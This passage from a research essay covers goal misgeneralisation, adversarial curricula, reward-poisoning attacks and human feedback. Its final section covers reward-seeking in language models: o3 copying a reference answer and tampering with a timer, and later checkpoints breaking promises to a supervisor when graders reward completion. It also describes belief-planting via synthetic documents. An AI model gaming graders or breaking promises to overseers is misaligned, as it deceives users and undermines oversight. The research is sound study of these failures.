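Here θ is the level, V(π, θ) is the average reward that learner π earns on it, and the maximum is over all possible learners π′. If the best mouse would earn 0.98 and this one sits in the corner until time runs out, its regret is 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, no mouse can earn anything, so the regret is zero.

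### Average loss and worst-case loss

The standard way to train on many levels is domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. Suppose α, the share of distinguishing levels, is 1 percent, and a corner-seeking mouse loses a full point on each of them. Its average loss is only 0.01. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can produce this mouse.

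An adversary that picks levels for high regret can choose only distinguishing levels, which gives the same mouse a loss of 1. If the mouse improves and goes for the cheese on 90 percent of distinguishing levels, its loss falls to 0.001 under fixed sampling. Under the adversary, its loss can still be as high as 1, because the adversary can choose only the levels where the mouse still fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Let ε be how far training may fall short of its objective, β the share of distinguishing levels after deployment, and C a loss that the wrong goal can exceed on each of them. If α ≤ ε, there is a learner that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment and satisfies both

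V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < best V(deployment) − βC

The proof constructs a learner that always pursues the wrong goal. Its loss is zero on ordinary levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

The adversarial objective is minimax regret, which means choosing the learner whose regret on the worst possible mix of levels Λ is smallest:

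min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Any learner within ε of this minimum satisfies

V(π, deployment) ≥ best V(deployment) − ε

for every mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The reason is that a learner that sees the whole maze could, in principle, take the best route in every one, so the minimum is zero. A learner within ε of zero on the worst mix is within ε of the best on every other mix.

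The first theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive fixed sampling. The second assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mix. If a real adversary and learner settle at a point where the adversary's mix is δ short of the worst, the guarantee loosens to ε + δ. If the adversary never finds a distinguishing level, δ could be close to 1, which would make the guarantee useless.

The adversary is useful because nobody has to know what the wrong goal is. A developer who already knew about the corner problem could just move the cheese more often. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose another way to give weight to rare situations, but it requires someone to think of those situations first. They split the intended behaviour into many requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark. A self-driving car's handling of hazards can then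 count heavily even if hazards are rare, and smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for a failure.

### How rare levels become common

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. One, robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. The program draws 256 new levels from the ordinary distribution. The learner plays them without training, and the adversary estimates its regret on each. The highest-regret levels stay in the store.
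2. The learner plays and trains on levels from the store, mostly those with the highest estimated regret. The adversary then updates its estimates.

The other, ACCEL, also copies the levels the learner has just trained on and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they could produce a distinguishing level only from one that was already distinguishing.

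The paper's settings show why a store of levels matters. Over 200 million training steps, domain randomisation generates roughly 1.6 million levels. When α is 0.001 percent, only about 16 of them are distinguishing, and the learner trains on each once. An adversary that finds one of those levels can keep presenting it as long as the mouse keeps running to the corner. Once the mouse runs to the cheese instead, the regret falls and the level drops out of the store.

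High regret is a better target for the adversary than low reward. When the researchers replaced the regret-seeking adversaries with ones that minimised the mouse's reward, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the mazes in the store for most values of α, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels. The mouse earned almost nothing from these mazes, and it failed to become competent even when the cheese was in the corner.

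Estimating regret requires knowing or approximating the best possible reward on a level. The practical estimator, max-latest, takes the highest reward the learner has ever earned on that level and subtracts the learner's current average. The other estimator, oracle-latest, replaces that highest earned reward with the true maximum, which it computes by searching for the best route. This search is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks, so oracle-latest shows what a better estimator might achieve.

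### Results in three mazes

The researchers varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines, and then tested the learners on distinguishing levels. They used two other mazes besides the corner maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally sits on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns the mouse a point and uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

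| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Wrong goal until α is about 10% | Wrong goal until α is about 1% | Wrong goal until α is about 10% |
| PLR⊥, max-latest | Right goal at 1% | Right goal at some values below 1% | Did not favour distinguishing levels |
| ACCEL, max-latest | Right goal at 1% | Right goal at some values below 1% | Worse than domain randomisation |
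| PLR⊥, oracle-latest | Right goal at 1% | Right goal at some values below 1% | Right goal at some values below 10% |
| ACCEL, oracle-latest | Right goal even at 0.001% | Right goal even at 0.001% | Right goal even at 0.001% |

In the corner maze, all four adversarial methods were robust at 1 percent, where domain randomisation failed. PLR⊥ with max-latest was the least robust of the four overall. Even when a method was robust, maps of the mouse's performance for each cheese position sometimes showed a few positions where it did poorly.

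The mice that failed could still navigate. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they carried more keys than they could use.

The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run because the learner also plays levels it doesn't train on, but the extra computation doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps. At an α of 0.1 percent, the mouse gradually learned to go for the cheese. At lower values of α, it still did worse than mice trained for 200 million steps with most of the adversarial methods.

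The thresholds also depend on how prominent the wrong goal is in the mouse's input. The dish had been encoded six times and the cheese only once. When both were encoded once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small values of α.

In all these runs, the learner and the selection of levels changed while the reward rule stayed frozen. The adversary received new information about where the current learner fell short of the goal, but not about what the goal was. The tests measured the learner's goals in levels that were rare or absent in ordinary training.

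### Misjudged regret

The exception in Keys and Chests comes from the max-latest estimator, which can detect regret on a level only if the learner has at some point done well there. A mouse heading for the corner may reach the cheese by chance, which sets a high mark for later attempts. It is much less likely to open three scattered chests quickly by chance. If a mouse has never opened more than one chest on a level and still averages one, max-latest estimates its regret as zero, though its true regret may be nearly two points. The adversary then has no reason to keep the level. ACCEL did worse than PLR⊥ here, apparently because it could also fill its store with edited copies of the wrong levels.

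*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced regret-based training and used a second learner to estimate regret. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the formula as the second learner's reward minus the first's. This estimate doesn't require computing the best route, but it could fail if both learners make the same mistake. If both mice run to the corner, the estimated regret is zero, no matter how much cheese they leave behind.

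*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments, and favours levels that the learner solves some of the time. Nobody had tested this approach against goal misgeneralisation when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote. It might miss the clearest cases, since a mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a level where the cheese is far from the corner.

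An adversary can also exploit the estimate that guides it. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary looks for actions that cause large prediction errors in a world model, a network that simulates an environment. In one setting, the adversary learned to swing the camera around wildly, which kept the measured error high without giving the model anything it could learn.

### Levels outside the adversary's reach

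With α at zero, neither adversary in the main experiments could find a distinguishing level, and the reward could not separate the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals call for exactly the same best behaviour in every training situation, a training method that guarantees only good performance in those situations may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal.

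Abdel Sadek and colleagues got around this by letting ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere. The mouse then learned the right goal even when α was zero. But whoever wrote the edits had decided that the cheese's position could vary, which provided the variation that ordinary training lacked. Edits that only moved walls would never have revealed the problem. Generators may become much more flexible now that language models can write environments, as in *COvolve* (2026).

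The adversary gives the mouse practice in situations that would otherwise be unfamiliar, which makes the mouse's goals harder to test. By the end of training, a successful mouse may have played thousands of mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so finding it in another such maze is only modest evidence of a lasting goal. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers limited the cheese in distinguishing levels to a small square around the corner during training, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. The adversarial methods still produced the right behaviour in some cases, while domain randomisation did poorly for every size of square.

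The guarantee also weakens when the learner can't see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is in one of two closed boxes and the mouse has time to open only one. Whichever it opens, its regret averages about 0.5 across the two levels. An adversary seeking the highest regret will keep choosing these levels, so the mouse has no incentive to fix a habit that gives it a regret of 0.3 on other levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning does stall in this way. Their refinement, ReMiDi, continues to improve the learner on the remaining levels.

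### A reward that is wrong in rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary could do harm. In the Absent Supervisor grid world, a learner loses points for crossing the forbidden square only when a supervisor is present, so a learner that always avoids the square takes an unnecessary detour when unsupervised. The faulty reward counts that detour as regret, so the adversary would pick more and more levels without a supervisor until the learner cut across the square.

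Domain randomisation would be less dangerous if levels with a faulty reward were rare, because the faulty reward would have little effect on training. An adversary that chooses the training levels amplifies whatever the reward favours in rare situations, much as an attacker training against a chatbot amplifies the judge's mistakes.

Minimax regret might also help when the reward itself is in doubt. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests that future work could minimise the worst-case regret over different assumptions about how closely the proxy reward tracks the true one. The adversary would then choose how the two rewards are related, instead of choosing a maze.

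### Why the corner comes first

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which goals appear, using a simplified cheese maze without inner walls. They trained with domain randomisation and put the cheese in a random position in 40 to 70 percent of levels. The mouse typically went through three stages. At first it moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. In some runs it skipped the middle stage.

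Their explanation is that training trades regret against complexity, which they estimate from how regret changes around the learner's current parameters. Average complexity was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. In their theory, an idealised learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with less regret once the number of games played, n, satisfies

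n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Under fixed sampling, the regret from ignoring the cheese shrinks in proportion to α. If the difference in complexity stays the same, cutting α from 10 percent to 0.1 percent makes the right-hand side of the formula 100 times as large, so the switch takes more than 100 times as many games. An adversary would make the switch happen sooner by raising the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues didn't test an adversary, and they say the link between their idealised learner and ordinary training remains an open question. But the formula fits the Cheese on a Dish result, where much longer training helped when α was 0.1 percent and made little difference when α was lower.

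Goals learned early may also persist through later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 learners to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second object. The learners chose fairly consistently between objects that had never appeared together in training, and they still favoured features of the first object even if the second shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the learners valued it more and the second object's other feature less. An adversary that starts late might therefore teach a mouse to value cheese without removing its attraction to the corner.

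### Always choosing option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with the correct answer always at option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. In the terms of the cheese maze, α was zero. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same questions with the options shuffled.

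On shuffled test questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82 percent after shuffled training. After training with A always correct, it scored 31 percent and chose A 94 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so a training set that fits two goals doesn't always produce the wrong one. Perhaps the shortcut would do little to improve the score of a model that already gets nearly every question right.

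The affected models could often still do the mathematics. Using an AI judge, Mishra and colleagues found that on 66 percent of the test questions, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model wrongly chose option A. The share was 19 percent under a stricter check that looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent after shuffled training. Given a harmful option and an honest one, it picked the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. A test that always made the harmful option A would have made the model look malicious, when it was following the position of the answer.

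Mishra and colleagues did not use an adversary, but one that could reorder the options would have exposed the habit of always choosing A immediately, since a model with that habit is wrong whenever the answer is elsewhere. The closest they came was training the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. Some models recovered on mathematics, but on the general-knowledge questions two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time. An adversary that reordered the options only in mathematics questions might therefore leave the habit in place, so it would need to vary the subject too.

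## Teachers that adjust rewards to the learner

An adversary that moves the cheese or reorders the options changes the learner's situations but not the reward rule. A teacher can instead keep the situation the same and change the reward for each action as the learner progresses. The clearest theory of how much this helps comes from computer security research on reward poisoning, in which an outsider alters a learner's rewards to make it adopt the outsider's chosen policy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, mention the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. They also point out that the same mathematics applies to a helpful teacher who uses rewards to bring a learner to a good policy quickly.

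### Rewards that depend on the learner's estimates

The learner in this theory uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. After each step it updates one entry:

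new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the environment's reward, δ is the teacher's adjustment to it, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions available in s′. α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, which is 0.9 in the experiments, discounts later rewards.

The teacher has access to the learner's whole table and update rule, but it can adjust each reward by at most Δ. Its target policy specifies the desired actions in some or all states. The teacher aims to minimize the number of steps at which the learner's table doesn't yet match that policy.

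A non-adaptive teacher chooses the reward adjustment δ using only the state, the action and the next state, so the learner effectively trains on a new, fixed reward function. An adaptive teacher also uses the learner's current table. It can calculate how each adjustment would change the table and choose δ accordingly, which makes it a strategic trainer, the leader in a leader-follower game.

### Walking into a wall

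Zhang and colleagues' main example is a row of states with a goal at the right end. Each move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The teacher's target policy for the learner is the same except in the leftmost state, where the learner should move left into the wall.

A frozen reward function can make this the best policy, but the learner has to visit the leftmost state to discover that. Once it has learned to move right elsewhere, it steps left only 5 percent of the time with ε = 0.1, and each extra state multiplies the expected time to reach the leftmost state by roughly 19. The frozen rewards can't draw the learner left by making leftward moves attractive along the way, because moving right would then no longer be the best policy in those states.

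An adaptive teacher can make those moves attractive for a while and then stop. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack works as follows:

1. The teacher ranks the states in which it wants a particular action, starting with the farthest from the learner's starting point.
2. It leads the learner to the farthest one by rewarding moves in that direction. Each adjustment is just large enough to put the desired action ahead of the others in the table, or an unwanted action behind.
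3. It teaches the desired action in that state.
4. It moves on to the next state in the ranking and keeps the earlier lessons in place.

The learner therefore learns first to walk left, then to bump into the wall, and then, one state at a time, to walk right again.

On a five-state row, the learner lost 9,430 of 100,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, under a frozen reward function with a limit of 0.2. It lost about 30 under the adaptive teacher, which had a limit of 1. The limits differ, but raising the limit helped the non-adaptive teachers only slightly. Adaptive teachers need to be able to make large adjustments, and at a limit of 0.1 they did no better than non-adaptive ones.

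The researchers then tried rows of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with a limit of 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive rewards they could find grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of adaptive teaching grew linearly.

The proofs cover less than these results suggest. The upper bound on the adaptive teacher's cost includes the factor

(number of actions / ε)^k

where k is the number of states in which the teacher wants a particular action. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, that is 20^k. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, in environments such as grid worlds, only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. In the row, the teacher has a preference in every state, so the linear growth there is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't predict. The exponential figure for non-adaptive teaching is also an upper bound, for one particular way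 of writing the rewards, and doesn't rule out a faster one.

Finding a good adaptive teacher is hard. Zhang and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning, treating the learner's table as part of the teacher's state. In four tests, a teacher trained from scratch never taught all the target actions. A teacher whose training started from the Fast Adaptive Attack did much better. In a 10-by-10 grid, it taught one target policy in about 500 steps, half as many as the original attack needed.

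### When the teacher can succeed

The teacher's limit Δ determines whether it can succeed. Adjusting every reward by Δ shifts any entry in the table by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, which is 10Δ here. In the leftmost state of the five-state row, moving right is worth about 0.14 more than hitting the wall. The teacher can raise one entry and lower the other, so it needs a Δ of at least 0.007. If Δ is above 0.132, a frozen reward function is guaranteed to work eventually. The theory doesn't settle what happens between these values, though every method worked at 0.1 in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to design rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions.

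Some policies can't be taught, whatever rewards the teacher gives. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that estimate an action's value as a weighted sum of its features. For example, when such a learner scores the three replies only on their polish, the good reply's value always lies halfway between the other two, so no choice of rewards can make it look strictly best.

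Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a general test. The test is whether there are rewards that put the target action ahead by a positive margin in every state the target policy visits, without changing the reward for the target action itself. A teacher can install the policy while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the number of episodes if and only if such rewards exist. Zhang and colleagues' threshold for frozen rewards is a special case of this test.

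The teaching strategy in that proof changes rewards according to a fixed rule, only when the learner departs from the target policy, and without using the learner's estimates. A frozen trainer can therefore control where a learner ends up just as well as an adaptive one. The main advantage of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive teacher is speed.

Neither paper shows that the policy would last after the teacher stopped altering the rewards. Zhang and colleagues measure the teacher's success only while it can still alter them. Afterwards, a Q-learner that kept exploring would receive the original rewards again and learn to walk away from the wall. A policy that the original rewards already favour would last, so a teacher that alters rewards only to speed up learning doesn't have this problem.

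The theory also applies whether or not the target is good. The learner and the rewards both change, and the teacher has complete information about the learner, but it starts with a target and receives no new information about the true goal. All the measurements are of behaviour in the training environment.

Researchers have since applied the distinction to other learners. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also defines an adaptive attacker as one that uses the agent's past interactions. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) study a teacher instead of an attacker and ask how few steps it needs to teach the learner, given how much control it has over the environment.

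### How people rate the same step

A human trainer can't read a table of estimates but can watch what the learner does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether what trainers see changes the feedback they give. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats.

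The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a safe detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, the dog took the same detour in all three conditions. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Advantage of the detour in the example below |
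|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | +6 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −4 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly before and punish the same step otherwise. A frozen reward function could not produce these ratings, because it would score the step the same way each time.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

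A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its value minus V(s), the average value of what the learner currently does in state s. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour's advantage is 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for one that always takes the shortest safe route. A trainer who bases feedback on advantage therefore praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner usually does better. Praise for the best action also fades to zero as the learner adopts it.

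Participants' feedback didn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but participants punished it slightly more than the dog that had got worse, though the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps participants were rating the dog against the progress they expected by the third round.

### An algorithm for changing feedback

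MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses the basic update rule of reinforcement learning with the person's feedback in place of Ψ. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, training converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The person has to judge the advantage from the learner's visible behaviour.

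An earlier method, TAMER, treats each rating as a sample of a fixed reward for that action, so the learner can abandon a correct action when the trainer praises it less. In one test, the researchers gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but when they gave it one more reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

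The researchers trained the robot on five behaviours with each method. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons. This comparison of COACH and TAMER is informal because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked. For one of the combined behaviours, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive teacher similarly leads its learner to the far end of the row before teaching it anything there.

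COACH also differs from the poisoned Q-learner in that its policy stays the same when teaching stops, because it updates only on feedback. No other reward acts on the robot, so the persistence of its behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. The robot and the feedback both changed, the trainer knew the intended behaviour throughout, and the trials covered only the trained behaviours.

### Praise that a literal learner exploits

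Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what people expect a learner to do with their feedback. People might expect the learner to maximise its total reward and set up incentives accordingly, or they might use praise to signal that an action was right and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour.

When a learner can repeat its steps, the behavior that earns the most reward can differ from the behavior the teacher wants. In the experiments, a virtual dog had to follow a path of four steps to a house without entering the garden. Suppose an owner gives +1 for each correct step and −0.5 for each step back along the path. A dog that goes straight to the house earns 4. If the day lasts up to ten steps, a dog that steps back and forth three times on the way earns 5.5. With no time limit, the dog would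 earn the most by stepping back and forth forever instead of entering the house. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

First, 39 people separately rated every possible step a dog could take, on a scale from −1 to +1. Of these, 36 created at least one loop that would be rewarding overall, judging by their own views of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned 1.20 on average. Some participants rewarded only correct steps, while others rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

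To test whether people remove the cycles once a dog has learned the task, the researchers scripted a dog that improved and then performed perfectly. After seven perfect days, the average total reward for the six-step loop was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. But people still gave an average of about 0.43 for each correct step before the last. If feedback were exactly an advantage, those rewards would have disappeared. COACH could cope with them, since extra praise for a correct step only strengthens it, but a learner that adds up its rewards could still exploit them.

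In the final experiments, 540 people trained dogs or a virtual child that actually learned from their feedback. Some of these learners maximised reward, and others treated it as evidence of the intended behaviour. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much less successful at getting the reward-maximising learners to reach the goal. The task wasn't too hard for these learners, since a simulated teacher that punished mistakes and rewarded only reaching the goal by the path could teach all of them.

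People didn't reward a learner less when it exploited their rewards. In the first of these experiments, they even gave slightly more reward to learners that planned ahead, which exploited the rewards better than learners that relied on trial and error. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the less successfully people trained it.

Human teachers in these studies therefore adapted to how well the learner was doing, but not to how it learned. In the scripted experiments, their estimates of the dog's ability closely tracked its true ability. They may still have been teaching strategically, but on the assumption that the learner interprets praise, as people seem to do. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful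 one.

### Wrongly assuming a strategic teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why it is risky to build learners that assume every signal is a deliberate lesson, even if people use rewards to communicate. The paper studies demonstrations instead of rewards, but the learner faces the same question of how much to infer from what a person does.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person walks where they want, choosing the grass half the time if it is allowed. A pedagogic person, who is trying to teach, always walks on the grass if it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is not allowed,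 which may be wrong if the person just preferred the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same payoff. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, and the pedagogic robot does so to a pedagogic one. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs rank as follows:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
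3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

When the person is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does better than the literal robot because it is the best response to that person. The literal robot does better with a pedagogic person than with a literal one because the pedagogic person has adjusted to it. When the person is literal, the literal robot is the best response, so a pedagogic robot with a literal person does worst of the four pairings. A learner that wrongly assumes its teacher is strategic therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes its teacher is not.

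The test used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Half the participants were just playing, and half knew that someone else would learn from their moves. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, although the difference was not significant.

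One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit only 70 percent of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mix of teachers lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal robot's, but the drop was too small to explain the whole result.

A more accurate model of people might not help either. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations in which one model assigns the data four times the likelihood that another does, but is worse at inferring the goals behind them. It fits the data better because it is more accurate at predicting actions that already make the goal clear, but it is less accurate at predicting ambiguous ones.

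These findings don't support the reward-maximising dogs, because even Milli and Dragan's literal robot treats what a person does as evidence of a goal. It is literal only in assuming that the person isn't deliberately teaching. Across both sets of experiments, the safest learner is one that interprets feedback without reading too much into it. Milli and Dragan measured whether the robot had identified the right goal, which is closer to testing its values than most studies of trainers come, but they didn't test how it would then behave.

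Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, reduce the risk by having the learner infer both what the teacher wants and what kind of teacher it has. Their learner, which picks mushrooms on a speaker's advice, estimates the value of each feature, such as colour, and how many future choices the speaker has in mind.

What a good teacher should say also depends on how many choices the learner has left to make. In the simulations, an instruction to pick a particular mushroom works best if the learner has only one choice to make. With more choices ahead, it works better to describe which features are good or bad, even if the feature described is irrelevant to the mushrooms in front of the learner. If the recommended mushroom is missing from the next patch, a learner that only follows instructions picks at random, while one that knows blue mushrooms are bad can still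 avoid them.

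## Learning the task or learning to please the grader

A language model may learn what its trainer will reward rather than what its developers want, and the two sometimes differ. Chatbots train on text that includes a great deal about how developers train and test chatbots, so they can form beliefs about the grader, the program or model that scores them. When an adaptive trainer changes its rewards, a model with such beliefs can keep up by coming to care about the intended task or by getting better at predicting the grader.

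### Reward-seeking and accidental exploits

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic test in an evaluation, or a monitor that checks a model in use.

By this definition, the agent that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon in OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment was not a reward-seeker. It stumbled on moves that scored well and repeated them, without representing the score. A coding model with a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped is not one either. The habit is reward hacking, but it stops earning reward as soon as the developers stop counting skipped tests as passes. A reward-seeker could recognise the change and look for something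 else that the grader accepts. It could also behave well for as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a shift from accidental exploits to deliberate ones. In one example, METR, which tests what AI agents can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a calculation. The model made its code copy the reference program's answer, called this a "cheating route" in a comment, and later tampered with the timer. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that cheat this way show that they know users don't want it, and disavow cheating when asked.

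Reward-seekers may want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, as the coding agent described earlier did. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers who look only for AIs that care about reward itself will miss related motives that are at least as plausible.

### Planting opposite beliefs

As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker acts just like a model that shares the developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because models sometimes recognised the test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted. The researchers therefore used further training:

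1. They choose a harmless feature of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers. Half describe a grader that prefers single quotes, and half describe users who prefer double quotes.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks.

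The grader gap is

share of code with single quotes when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model's responses match the grader's preferences more than the users'. The documents describe each party's preferences but never how AI models respond, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

The documents have to include both preferences because a model may infer one from the other. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying only that EU law favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

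To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, probably because its training had been the least successful.

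### Early and late checkpoints of o3

The main test used four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from successive stages of a run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties as training progressed. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. It's therefore unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, which should have widened the gaps in every conflict. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others.

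Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. According to the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. According to the second copy's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column is the first copy's odds of breaking it divided by the second copy's.

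| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

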